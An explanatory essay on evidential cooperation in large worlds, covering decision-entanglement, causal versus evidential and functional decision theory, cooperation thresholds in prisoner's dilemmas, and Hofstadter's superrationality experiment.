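# Decision-entanglement in evidential cooperation in large worlds: when agents of different origin can cooperate without contact

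## Background: cooperating with agents one can never meet

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a proposal in decision theory that agents who can never meet, exchange messages or affect one another may still have reason to serve one another's values. On this view, deciding to help gives an agent evidence that others who reason the same way are deciding to help too. Oesterheld (2017) proposed the idea in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, combining a view about rational choice with the premise that the universe extends far beyond anything humans can observe. ECL works only between agents whose choices vary together, a relation called decision-entanglement. How far that relation extends between agents with different origins and different values is disputed.

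### The prisoner's dilemma

The argument starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game that historians usually credit to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997). Two players each choose once, in isolation, whether to cooperate or defect. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, set the payoffs in dollars: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and otherwise 5 for the defector and nothing for the cooperator. From one player's side the game looks like this:

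| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

Defecting yields 5 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. Defection does better either way, so game theorists say that it dominates cooperation. The other player can reason identically, so two players who follow this argument get 1 each, although they could have got 3 each by cooperating. This result depends only on the order of the payoffs. It holds in any game where a player does best by defecting alone, second best when both cooperate, third best when both defect, and worst by cooperating alone.

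### Playing against a copy

Now suppose the opponent is a perfect copy of the player, has the same information, and decides deterministically in another room. The payoffs are unchanged and neither player can influence the other, but they must either both cooperate or both defect. The main decision theories disagree about whether this should affect the player's choice.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an act should be judged by what it causes. Let q be the probability that the copy cooperates. The player's choice cannot affect the copy's, so a CDT agent uses the same q for both options. Cooperating is then worth 3q, and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 4q + 1, which is always larger. She defects, her copy defects, and each gets 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperating here "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it would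 be a sign that the copy cooperates but would not cause the copy to do so.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should judge an act by how good she expects the world to be given that she performs it. An EDT agent therefore lets the probability of the copy's choice depend on her own. The copy is certain to choose as she does, so she gets 3 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, and she therefore cooperates. She also cooperates with an imperfect copy if it is likely enough to match her choice. If the other player matches her with probability p, whichever choice she makes, the expected value of cooperating is 3p and that of defecting is 5(1 − p) + p, so cooperating is better when p exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

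Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, reach cooperation by a different argument. Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure is run. An FDT agent facing her copy reasons that they both run the same procedure and so will make the same choice. She gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so she cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the pair to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must show the same answer to the same sum even though neither affects the other's display.

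The difference between EDT and FDT has no effect when the opponent is a copy, but it may matter a good deal when the opponent is only somewhat similar. An EDT agent gives weight to any correlation that remains after she has considered everything else she knows, while an FDT agent gives weight to it only where her act and the other's depend on the same computation. The usual test case is an imaginary lesion that causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. On the simplest version of EDT, the agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes because the lesion is not computing her decision. FDT also has a gap. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) notes that treating a twin's policy as a consequence of one's own would require something like a formal theory of logical causality.

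Philosophers disagree about which of these views is right. Much of the debate concerns Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she predicted that the agent would leave a visible thousand dollars behind. CDT agents take both boxes, for the same reason that they defect against their twins. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30 per cent of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes and about 20 per cent favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory leaned further towards taking both. ECL therefore depends on a position that a sizeable minority of philosophers hold.

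A committed CDT agent can cooperate with copies of herself if she binds herself before they are made. If she learns today that someone will copy her tonight, she can bind herself now to cooperate tomorrow, which causes her future copies to cooperate too. This works only with copies made from a future version of her. Agents elsewhere in the universe have separate histories, so, as Oesterheld points out, the method does not extend to them (though a weaker version does if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct).

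Decisions can also be correlated between agents who are not perfect copies. Oesterheld gives examples of near-copies: one has forgotten a childhood memory, another is better at basketball, and a third reads the rules of the game in a different typeface. These differences don't affect the reasoning that produces the choice, so the agents are still very likely to choose the same way. The correlation weakens as the differences grow, and Oesterheld concedes that in practice it will seldom be as strong as the thought experiments assume.

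Hofstadter used the term "superrationality" for cooperating because agents who reason alike will make the same choice. A superrational player compares the outcome if all such agents cooperate with the outcome if they all defect, and chooses the action that leads to the better one.

### From one copy to a large universe

ECL applies this reasoning to agents whom nobody on Earth will ever observe, and it depends on there being a great many of them. *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, written by Lukas Gloor for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research institute, gives the simplest reason to think there are. Light from beyond a certain distance has not had time to reach us since the Big Bang, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if nothing existed beyond that distance.

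Measurements of the curvature of space are consistent with this picture but don't prove it. A universe with flat or negatively curved space is infinite if space has the simplest overall shape, though even flat space could in principle wrap round on itself and be finite. *It's All Ok* (2025) describes the observed universe as "exceedingly flat", with a hint of negative curvature with a radius of about 21 Hubble lengths (a Hubble length is roughly 14 billion light years). *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026), which draws on a large survey of distant galaxies and quasars, also reports results consistent with flatness and a preference for negative curvature. That preference is only about two standard deviations, which is weak by the standards of physics. The claim that the universe is very large is therefore well supported, and it is reasonable to extrapolate that it is infinite. The argument can also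 rest on other kinds of large world. Oesterheld uses "multiverse" for any physical theory that implies enough agents, including one with a single endless space.

Perhaps only a tiny fraction of civilisations contain anyone who thinks about cooperation the way a particular human does. If the number of civilisations is vast, there are still many such agents, and if it is infinite and conditions vary enough, there are infinitely many. But if the total of good and bad is already infinite, no act seems to change it, and it becomes unclear how to rank acts. Gloor grants that this might be a strong objection to ECL, but observes that it would count equally against any ethical theory that adds up value, and hopes for a general solution.

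Some of these similar reasoners must also want different things. Two agents with identical values have nothing to trade, since each is already doing what the other would wish. Gloor expects a variety of values because the way someone reasons about a decision does not seem to determine what they care about. For example, an agent who will receive apples and an agent who will receive money face the same problem if each wants the reward equally badly. Much of the later dispute about ECL concerns this step, because it requires agents who decide in similar ways but have different values.

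Both sides must also care about what happens far away. In many ethical theories, suffering counts the same wherever it occurs, so people who hold such views can gain from events they will never hear of. Someone who cares only about their own surroundings gains nothing from ECL, because distant agents cannot affect those surroundings.

The gain from cooperating comes mostly from diminishing returns. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) uses toy models in which value grows with the square root of the resources spent on it. For example, suppose two distant civilisations have 100 units of resources each, and each civilisation's values gain, in each region, the square root of the resources spent on them there. If each civilisation spends everything on its own values, each gets 10 from its own region and nothing from the other. If each instead divides its resources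 equally between the two sets of values, without sending any to the other region, each gets about 7.1 from each region, or 14.1 in all, which is about 40 per cent more.

The result requires diminishing returns to spending within each region. If value rose in proportion to spending, the even split would give each civilisation 50 from each region instead of 100 from one, and neither would gain. The result also requires that value add up across regions. If a civilisation's returns diminished with total spending across both regions, it would gain nothing from spreading the spending out. Treutlein assumes that value adds up this way, which is true for someone who wants to maximise total well-being but not for someone who cares about average well-being across the whole universe.

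The same example has the form of a prisoner's dilemma. A civilisation gets 17.1 if it keeps everything for itself while the other shares, 14.1 if both share, 10 if neither does, and 7.1 if it shares alone. These payoffs follow the same order as Hofstadter's 5, 3, 1 and 0. Traders on Earth escape such dilemmas with contracts, or by refusing to deal again with someone who cheated them. Neither method works across distances that no signal can cross. Only a correlation between the two civilisations' choices could still tie one's help to the other's.

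Isolation also has an advantage, because one's own decision may be some of the better evidence available about an agent in an unreachable region. Oesterheld imagines a game with twenty players in which a postal worker with an excellent record of prediction tells one player that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. That player's own choice then gives almost no further evidence about theirs, and the reason to cooperate is gone. People on Earth usually have similar information about one another, from reputation or experience of human nature, so Oesterheld applies the argument for cooperation to distant agents and expects it to change little between neighbours.

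### A trade between two civilisations

Oesterheld gives an example of what the agents might exchange. One agent cares only about reducing involuntary suffering and lives in a civilisation that has already removed nearly all of it. She can work on the suffering that remains, which is worth 1 unit to her and to others with her values, or she can help build a society of happy people who make art and do science, which is worth 100 units to distant agents who care about such things. Another agent, far away, cares chiefly about art and about how interesting the world is. Her world has plenty of both, but it also has wars, lonely people and blood sports that nobody has stopped, and she could relieve much of that suffering while giving up little of what she values.

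Suppose that she faces the same figures and that the units are comparable, as Oesterheld assumes for the example. If both help, each gets 100. If neither does, each gets 1. An agent who helps alone gets 0, and one who receives help without giving any gets 101. Because each agent gains 100 from being helped and loses only 1 by helping, an EDT agent needs only a 50.5 per cent chance that the other will match her choice, compared with 71 per cent in Hofstadter's game. If the two reason alike, each can take her own decision to help as evidence that the other is helping.

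The cooperating agents need not have each other in mind. Gloor stresses that a cooperator should help whichever values she is best placed to help, expecting that whoever is best placed to help hers will do the same. The agents she helps and the agents who help her may be different. They also don't have to model each other in detail. This separates ECL from acausal trade, in which each party simulates the other's decision procedure to check that its own cooperation secures the other's. In ECL, an agent instead treats its own decision as evidence of what the others will decide. For the general case, Oesterheld recommends that every cooperator pursue a compromise utility function, a weighted sum of all the cooperators' values.

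### The name, and the open question

Oesterheld called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR), and Gloor's explanation uses that name. Researchers later renamed it evidential cooperation in large worlds. CLR's *Overview* of the literature lists work under the new name from 2017 to 2025 and notes that the topic is not currently among the institute's research priorities. Oesterheld traces the basic argument for cooperating with similar agents through Hofstadter's 1983 column to papers by the philosophers Lawrence Davis (1977) and Terence Horgan (1981).

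Someone who already rejects CDT can fairly easily grant most of the steps from the prisoner's dilemma to ECL. The similarity of the agents is harder to grant. It is stipulated in the copy case, but for the universe at large, proponents of ECL have to say what it consists in and which agents have it. Gloor warns that finding superrationality convincing is one small part of how a person reasons and does not by itself make two people's choices correlate. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, suspects that agents correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who do not. The correlation would then be weakest between agents with different values, who are the ones with something to trade. ECL therefore depends on which distant agents are similar to someone on Earth in the required way, and on whether enough of them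 hold different values.

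## What it means for two decisions to be entangled

Suppose Alice and Bob face the same prisoner's dilemma and cannot communicate. Let x be Alice's probability that Bob cooperates given that she cooperates, and let y be her probability that he cooperates given that she defects. Their decisions are positively entangled when x is greater than y, which means her cooperating is evidence that he cooperates too. If Bob is her perfect copy, x is 1 and y is 0. If her choice gives her no evidence about his, x and y are equal, whether both are high or low. The gap x − y measures the strength of the entanglement.

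The definition applies to one decision problem at a time, so Alice's and Bob's choices may be certain to match in a prisoner's dilemma even if they order different dinners.

Entangled decisions can involve different physical acts. Oesterheld imagines Anna bandaging a wound in her right arm with her left hand. Anyone who saw this and then met a man with a wounded left arm would expect him to bandage his left arm, not his right. Similarly, in ECL, one agent's reducing suffering may correspond to another's making art. For the same reason, a player called Dennis can't exploit the link by adopting the rule that everyone should cooperate except people called Dennis. For a player called Dana, the corresponding rule exempts people called Dana. If Dennis adopts his rule, that is evidence that the others are exempting themselves too.

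Both probabilities take into account everything Alice knows when she chooses. Suppose she and Bob may share a gene that inclines people to be generous. If she has already noticed that inclination in herself, cooperating after a calculation may tell her nothing more about his genes. Oesterheld compares this to a wet lawn, which is no evidence of rain for someone who knows that the sprinkler was on. Alice also knows that she is reasoning about the correlation, and a commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, an online discussion of objections to the idea, points out that the correlation has to hold even given that she is taking it into account. Two people who have always behaved alike may stop doing so if only one of them starts to reason this way.

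It follows that x and y are degrees of belief and not frequencies. If two similar agents cooperated every time for a thousand rounds, a statistician would find no correlation in the record, because a quantity that never varies cannot correlate with anything. Oesterheld therefore says that correlation between decisions makes sense only on the Bayesian view of probability, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. (Whether some fact about the agents makes such beliefs correct is disputed.)

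Entanglement could also be negative, with y greater than x, in which case Alice's cooperation would be evidence against Bob's cooperating. Oesterheld doubts that this is common. Someone who learned that one randomly chosen agent elsewhere cooperates would normally raise their estimate of how many others do. Also, the agents in a group of three or more can't all be opposites of each other, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C match. With cooperation counted as 1 and defection as 0, the average covariance between pairs of n agents can be as high as 1/4 but can't fall below −1/(4(n − 1)), which is close to zero when n is large. Any particular agent could still be an exception.

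### Causes, coincidences and shared computations

x can exceed y through ordinary causation. If Bob sees Alice cooperate and cooperates in response, her cooperation makes his more likely by causing it. In ECL, the agents are too far apart to influence each other, but one agent's choice can be equally good evidence of the other's. Leslie (1991) imagines having a double in the other half of the universe who is bound to do whatever he does. If he wants a bird killed there, he can throw a stone at one here. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" to signal that it isn't true causation, although he thinks it is just as good for guaranteeing that things get done.

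Two decisions can match without being entangled. Suppose that two CDT agents on different planets, with nothing in common but their decision theory, each defect because defection dominates. Their choices agree, but if Alice knows that such an agent will defect whatever she does, her own choice gives her no evidence about what it will do. Similarly, two copies of a simple program that always cooperates would cooperate with each other, but an EDT agent who met one should defect and collect 5. With Hofstadter's payoffs, the expected values for an EDT agent are as follows.

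| Other player | x | y | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Player who matches her 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Program that always cooperates | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Agent who always defects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Player who tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

She cooperates only with the copy and with the player who usually matches her. If she cooperates, the always-cooperating program is as certain to cooperate as the copy is. They differ in y, which is what she can expect from each if she defects.

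FDT uses a narrower relation, which Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems have it when they compute the same function, as two calculators do. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are not related in this way, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the owner in Paris had bought a green one. The relation does not require a shared history. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine finding two calculators on different sides of the universe and concluding that humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently. They suggest that two species might arrive at the same decision theory in the same way. Treutlein likewise says the link in ECL may be a logical dependency with no common cause, or one whose common cause is abstract, namely the similarity of the agents' reasoning and situations.

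If Alice knows that Bob is running her decision procedure, and she hasn't yet worked out what it will recommend, then x exceeds y. Subjunctive dependence is therefore one way for two agents to be entangled. But x can also exceed y without subjunctive dependence, for example if a shared gene leaves some correlation between their decisions even after Alice has taken her own inclinations into account. Only an EDT agent would consider that correlation when deciding.

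A single figure for similarity may not show whether two decisions are linked or match by coincidence. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers an FDT agent whose decision has an 80 per cent correlation with her opponent's. When she supposes that her procedure outputs cooperation, she gives a probability of 0.8 to his cooperating. This fixes x but not y, the probability that he cooperates if she defects. If y is 0.2, they are the 80 per cent match in the table and she should cooperate. If y is 0.8, he is equally likely to cooperate whatever she does, so there is no link and defecting is worth 4.2 to her. The paper therefore has the FDT agent cooperate only if the correlation is real and strong enough.

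### Entangled agents who still defect

Two CDT agents who are perfect copies are as entangled as any two agents can be, but they still defect. So this kind of cooperation requires both that the agents' decisions be entangled and that each agent follow a decision theory that gives weight to the entanglement.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, agreed that players who cooperate with a like-minded partner may justifiably believe that the partner will probably cooperate too. He still thought it rational to defect because of the dominance argument, however alike the two are and however certain they may be of deciding alike. He could therefore accept every probability that an EDT agent would assign and still disagree with her about how to act on it.

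Standard game theory has a similar gap. In a correlated equilibrium, players' actions may depend on a shared signal, as when two drivers obey the same traffic light. But a player counts as rational if she could not gain by deviating alone while everyone else carries on as before. This leaves out whatever her deviation would indicate about the others. For this reason, Treutlein instead uses dependency equilibria, an idea from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In a dependency equilibrium, every action a player might take has the highest expected value for her, given what that action indicates about everyone else's actions.

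If a CDT agent is certain to defect, her cooperation has probability zero, so the probability that her copy cooperates given that she cooperates is undefined. Spohn's method gives every action a small positive probability, computes the conditional probabilities, and then takes their limit as the small probability goes to zero. For perfect copies, x stays at 1 at every step, because any change in one copy's reasoning would also occur in the other's.

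For agents who are not copies, the method barely constrains x. Treutlein proves that any outcome can be a dependency equilibrium if it leaves no player worse off than some Nash equilibrium (an outcome in which no player could gain by changing her own action alone). This includes mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but the proof works by choosing beliefs that make cooperation the better choice, and it gives no reason to think that real agents ought to hold those beliefs. The mathematics takes x and y as given, so an argument for ECL has to get their values from elsewhere. Oesterheld suspects that no simple general rule will provide them.

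Treutlein also proves a converse, that if the players' actions are independent, the only dependency equilibria are Nash equilibria. In his model of ECL, where value adds up across regions, everyone then pursues their own values in their own region. A superrational agent who is entangled with nobody therefore has no reason, on these grounds, to act differently from a CDT agent. If she wrongly believes that she is entangled with someone who always defects, she cooperates and gets 0, whereas a CDT agent would get 1.

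### How much entanglement cooperation requires

In Hofstadter's game, cooperating is worth 3x to Alice and defecting is worth 5y + (1 − y), which equals 1 + 4y. If she follows EDT, she cooperates when

3x > 1 + 4y.

This is more demanding than x > y. If x is 0.6 and y is 0.5, the decisions are positively entangled, but cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting is worth 3. Alice never has reason to cooperate if x is 1/3 or less, or if y is 1/2 or more. But she can have reason to cooperate even when she expects Bob to defect. If x is 0.4 and y is 0, he will probably defect whatever she does, and she should still cooperate, because an expected 1.2 is better than a certain 1.

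Alice may find it hard to estimate x and y directly. Buhler (2022), in *What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?*, derives them from two other quantities. Let e be Alice's credence that her choice and Bob's are identical, and let r be the probability that he cooperates if the two choices are unconnected. Then

x = e + (1 − e)r and y = (1 − e)r.

If she cooperates, Bob does so either because they are linked or because he happened to. If she defects, he cooperates only if they are not linked and he happened to. Putting these into the earlier condition gives

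e > (1 + r)/(3 + r).

The threshold probability that she and Bob are linked is 1/3 if Bob would certainly defect when not linked to her, 3/7 if he would be as likely to cooperate as not, and 1/2 if he would certainly cooperate. The middle case is equivalent to requiring that an imperfect copy match her more than 5/7 of the time, because at that threshold she and Bob are linked with probability 3/7 and match by chance in half of the remaining 4/7, which adds 2/7.

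Alice needs more confidence in the link when an unconnected Bob is more cooperative, because she then has more to gain by defecting. Defecting gains her 2 against a cooperator, since she gets 5 instead of 3, but only 1 against a defector.

The same reasoning works for any prisoner's dilemma. Call the payoffs T, R, P and S from best to worst, so that in Hofstadter's game they are 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the two are linked, cooperating gains Alice R − P, because both cooperate instead of both defecting. If they are not linked, cooperating costs her T − R against a cooperator and P − S against a defector, so her expected loss is

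L = r(T − R) + (1 − r)(P − S).

Buhler's general condition, rearranged, is that she should cooperate when

e > L/(L + R − P).

When T is 4 instead of 5, cooperating lowers Alice's payoff by exactly 1 whatever Bob does, so r drops out and the threshold is 1/3. Buhler shows that this happens in every game where a player's payoff is the sum of one amount that depends on her own action and another that depends on the other player's. The threshold is then the amount a player loses by cooperating divided by the amount the other player gains from it. In terms of the original probabilities, Alice should cooperate when x − y is greater than this ratio.

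This simplifies the calculation for ECL, where Treutlein's models assume that payoffs add up in this way. In Oesterheld's example of the agent who cares about suffering and the agent who cares about art, helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 100, so a credence of just over 1 per cent in the link is enough. This is equivalent to the 50.5 per cent chance of matching, because unconnected agents who each toss a coin already match half the time. The two civilisations with 100 units of resources each need a higher credence, about 41 per cent, because an even split lowers each one's own payoff by about 2.9 and raises the other's by about 7.1. A lower credence would be enough if they shared less, because with square-root returns the first units given away reduce the giver's payoff very little and increase the recipient's a great deal.

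Lewis had reached the additive version of this result in 1979. In his game, each prisoner can take a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if the other doesn't take the thousand. He described the other prisoner as a replica whose choice might predict one's own. He measured the replica's reliability as the average of the probability that their choices match if one takes the thousand and the probability that they match if one doesn't. The two ways of reckoning recommend different choices when this average exceeds (1 + k)/2, where k is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. Since the average reliability equals (1 + x − y)/2, Lewis's condition reduces to x − y > k, where k is again cost divided by benefit. If value is proportional to money, k is 0.001 and the required reliability is 0.5005.

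So the other prisoner can be a very poor replica and still be reliable enough. Lewis thought that an ordinary fellow prisoner, who is probably not much like oneself, might well qualify. He said the other prisoner would not qualify if the two are too unlike, if both tend to choose at random, or if the thousand is worth too much relative to the million. In those cases, EDT and CDT both recommend defecting. The second condition can hold even for agents who are alike in every respect. If both habitually decide such things on impulse, one agent's choice would still be little evidence of the other's.

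These thresholds apply to games with one other player. In ECL, Alice also has to weigh how entangled her decision is with those of agents who share her values against how entangled it is with everyone else's.

### All or nothing, or a matter of degree

In Buhler's account, entanglement on a single decision is all or nothing. Alice's and Bob's choices are either bound to be the same or unconnected. Others, including Oesterheld and DiGiovanni, write as though entanglement comes in degrees.

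For a single choice, the two descriptions give the same answer. Suppose Alice has a credence of 0.4 that she and Bob are linked, and thinks that an unconnected Bob would cooperate with probability 0.25. Then x is 0.55 and y is 0.15. Now suppose she is sure that they are only loosely similar, and that her cooperating raises the probability of his from 0.15 to 0.55. Since x and y are the same, her options have the same values (1.65 for cooperating and 1.6 for defecting). In both cases she should cooperate, by a narrow margin. In general x − y equals e, so uncertainty about a complete link has the same effect as certainty about a partial one. Buhler therefore sees no need to model partial entanglement separately. The translation works for any positive link, but not for a negative one, since a credence can't be less than zero. To represent a negative link, Alice would need some credence that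 Bob is bound to do the opposite of what she does.

Treutlein models the many-agent case in much the same way. He divides agents into cooperators, who use the same or an equivalent decision procedure, and everyone else, whose choices he assumes are independent of the cooperators' choices. An agent who thinks another is somewhat similar to her is then uncertain which group the other belongs to. Treutlein grants that the independence assumption is not entirely realistic, because a cooperator might also regard her own cooperation as evidence about agents outside the group.

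The two descriptions do differ in what they imply for an agent who learns more. If entanglement is all or nothing, an agent who learned exactly how a distant stranger reasons would end up with a credence of either 0 or 1 that their decisions are entangled, and for two creatures with separate evolutionary histories it could easily be 0. If entanglement comes in degrees, a partial correlation might survive full knowledge of both agents' reasoning, though it is not obvious what that correlation would consist in if both decide deterministically. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for weaker dependence when a predictor's model of an agent is imperfect or the agent's choice is partly random, much as a cosmic ray might make one of two calculators show the wrong sum. Running the same computation with a chance of error is different from running two computations that merely resemble each other.

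In Treutlein's model, uncertainty about whether an agent is a cooperator has the same effect as giving that agent less weight. When the number of agents is very large, a uniform reduction does little harm because plenty of cooperators remain. But the reduction may not be uniform, since Treutlein notes that an agent may think those who share her values are more likely to be cooperators than those who don't. DiGiovanni suspects this pattern.

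## Why two superrational agents need not be entangled

Hofstadter's 1983 column appears to give x and y without the need to estimate them. If Alice knows that she and Bob are both rational, she can infer that they will reach the same answer, so x is 1 and y is 0. She doesn't need to know his upbringing, species or values. If this inference held for everyone who accepts superrationality, ECL would have many entangled agents with different values.

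### Hofstadter's argument

The argument in Hofstadter's column has four steps.

1. Reasoning alone determines whether to cooperate.
2. A valid argument compels every rational thinker, so every ideally rational player will find the answer.
3. The players will therefore all cooperate or all defect.
4. Each player does better if all cooperate than if all defect, so each should cooperate.

Hofstadter compares the players to a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who both divide 507 by 13. Both will get 39, although neither affects the other. He uses the same example to answer the objection that a player can safely defect if the others' answers are already in front of her in sealed envelopes, since her choice can't alter them. He imagines that the envelopes hold answers to the division instead. A pupil who first gets 49 and then finds her mistake will change her mind about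 what the other envelopes contain, even though the contents stay the same.

Step 3 implies only that the choices will match, and two CDT agents who both defect also match. Step 4 requires that, as far as the player knows, everyone might cooperate or everyone might defect. Oesterheld makes this explicit by describing a participant who doesn't yet know which choice is rational. She does know that if she decides by abstract reasoning and not on a whim, she and the other rational participants will all make the rational choice. Until she finishes reasoning, each answer she might reach is evidence that they reach it too.

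Hofstadter also considers whether the players could do better by randomising. If both cooperate with the same probability p, each expects 1 + 3p − p² dollars. This rises steadily from 1 when p is 0 to 3 when p is 1, so certain cooperation is best.

The argument works only if both players are rational and each relies on the other's being rational, on the other's relying on her being rational, and so on without end. Hofstadter reserves the word "superrational" for groups of reasoners who stand in this relation, so by his definition nobody is superrational alone. But people also call a single person superrational if she merely finds the argument convincing. If Alice and Bob are both superrational in this second sense, it doesn't follow that Bob's choice varies with Alice's. They may agree that ideal reasoners would make the same choice without being ideal reasoners themselves, or without knowing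 that the other is one.

A small doubt on this point can be enough to prevent cooperation. Hofstadter's friend Wolf, a mathematician, invented a game in which twenty former classmates each sit in front of a button. Anyone who presses gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. A player who thinks the others decide independently must be about 89 per cent sure that each of them will refrain before refraining is worth more than $100 on average. Hofstadter describes how a player who notices herself wavering may infer that the others are wavering too. This gives her a better reason to press, and the same reasoning spreads until most of them press. Here the players' resemblance makes cooperation less likely. Wolf said that he would press even if the other players were all logicians.

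### The letter to twenty friends

Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each to telephone him with a choice to cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma, along with a short explanation. Each choice would count against all nineteen other players, and *Scientific American* would pay the usual $5, $3, $1 or $0 for each pairing. Everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. A lone defector would get $95, and the others would get $54 each. Hofstadter asked his friends to consult nobody and to aim only to maximize their own winnings.

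Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector got $43 and each cooperator $15. The defectors included Robert Axelrod, whose research had shown how well cooperative strategies do when the same players meet repeatedly. Several defectors gave some form of the dominance argument. Hofstadter complains that some cooperators chose C for the wrong reasons. One had tossed a coin, the philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better about money gained by cooperating, and another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector.

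This is poor evidence about how superrational agents behave, because there may have been none among the twenty players. The letter said that the recipients were all very bright, but not that everyone would decide by reason alone or that everyone had been told so. Hofstadter's argument depends on that assurance, and he later wished he had included a paragraph giving it. The test does count against a looser version of step 2, on which intelligent people who think hard about the game will arrive at the same answer. The players split 14 to 6, and those who made the same choice often had different reasons for it.

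One of the friends, Scott Buresh, assumed that the others thought as he did but still treated his choice as independent of theirs. He felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, inferred that about a third of the players would cooperate, and calculated that his best response was to defect. Hofstadter points out that this calculation always favours defecting. If k of the other nineteen cooperate, a player gets 19 + k dollars more by defecting than by cooperating. Buresh used his inclination to cooperate as evidence of what the others would do, but he didn't consider that they might be making the same calculation.

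Whether this was a mistake depends on how many of the others would have made the same calculation. Suppose that m of the nineteen are certain to choose as a given player does, that k of the rest will cooperate regardless, and that the remainder will defect. Cooperating earns her 3(m + k) and defecting earns her 19 + 4k, so she should cooperate only if

3m > 19 + k.

She needs at least seven linked players if nobody outside her group cooperates, and at least nine if six people will cooperate anyway. A convinced superrationalist who had correctly guessed how Hofstadter's friends reasoned would therefore have defected. Hofstadter accepts the principle behind this, since he says that anyone who feels the decisions are independent should defect.

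### Symmetry and dominance

Hofstadter argues from symmetry that the players will act alike because their positions are identical. The standard view in game theory is that they should defect. Howard, in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, lists three arguments for this view: mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, defecting has the better worst case, and defecting dominates cooperating. He considers the dominance argument the most powerful.

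In *Superrationality*, a message to an online discussion list, Finney (2006) uses a dominance argument against Hofstadter. He accepts that two rational players will do the same thing, but argues that both will defect, because rational players eliminate dominated options and cooperation is dominated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses symmetry to reach mutual defection, by extending the dominance argument from one player to the other. Symmetry alone therefore supports the claim that the players will choose the same action, but not the claim that they will cooperate.

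The comparison with arithmetic makes this objection harder to answer. A schoolgirl who would win a prize if 507 divided by 13 were 49 has no reason to conclude that it is. Similarly, if defection is already the rational choice, a player's preference for $57 over $19 doesn't seem to change that.

The best reply is that CDT and EDT disagree about the rule for eliminating dominated options, so appealing to dominance can't settle the dispute between them. The rule compares cooperating with defecting while holding the other player's choice fixed, and a player who expects that choice to match her own has no reason to hold it fixed. The same reply works against Howard's other two arguments. The test for a Nash equilibrium also holds the other player's choice fixed. Defecting has the better worst case only if the other player might defect when she cooperates. If their choices are certain to match,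 the worst she can get in Howard's version of the game is 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The schoolgirl's preference for 49 plays no part in the division, whereas a player's comparison of the two uniform outcomes is part of the reasoning that produces her choice.

Finney puts less weight on this rebuttal than on the facts that Hofstadter's friends found the argument unconvincing and that economists never adopted it. Neither fact is strong evidence that the argument is invalid, but both suggest that few people's decisions would be linked to those of someone who acted on it.

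A related objection is that superrationality changes the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, one player can cooperate while the other defects. If that can't happen, the players are choosing between $3 each and $1 each, and there is no dilemma. A defender can answer that the rules still let a player write either letter, even when the other answers are already in their envelopes. Superrationality changes what she believes about those answers, and she needs a reason for that belief.

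The payoff table can't establish that the players' decisions are linked, since Hofstadter's game is symmetric even if one player decides by tossing a coin. The argument for cooperating requires the players themselves to be alike, as well as their positions. One contributor to *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, an online discussion of the column, reads Hofstadter as suggesting that people have physical decision routines and can reason about them, including about whether other people's routines resemble their own. The contributor considers this the core insight of timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky proposed before functional decision theory (FDT). An argument from similar routines is more defensible than an appeal to the universality of reason, but it requires showing in each case that the routines are similar.

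### What Oesterheld assumes

Oesterheld separates the two grounds for cooperating by describing two versions of Hofstadter's letter. Each of twenty people can cooperate, which adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, or defect, which adds $5 to their own. Each gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. One version of the letter says that the organiser chose the participants for their rationality, and the other says that they think in similar ways about strange decision problems. Oesterheld generally prefers to argue from similarity, which he considers more rigorous. That argument also applies more widely, because agents on distant planets have no organiser to assure them that they are all rational.

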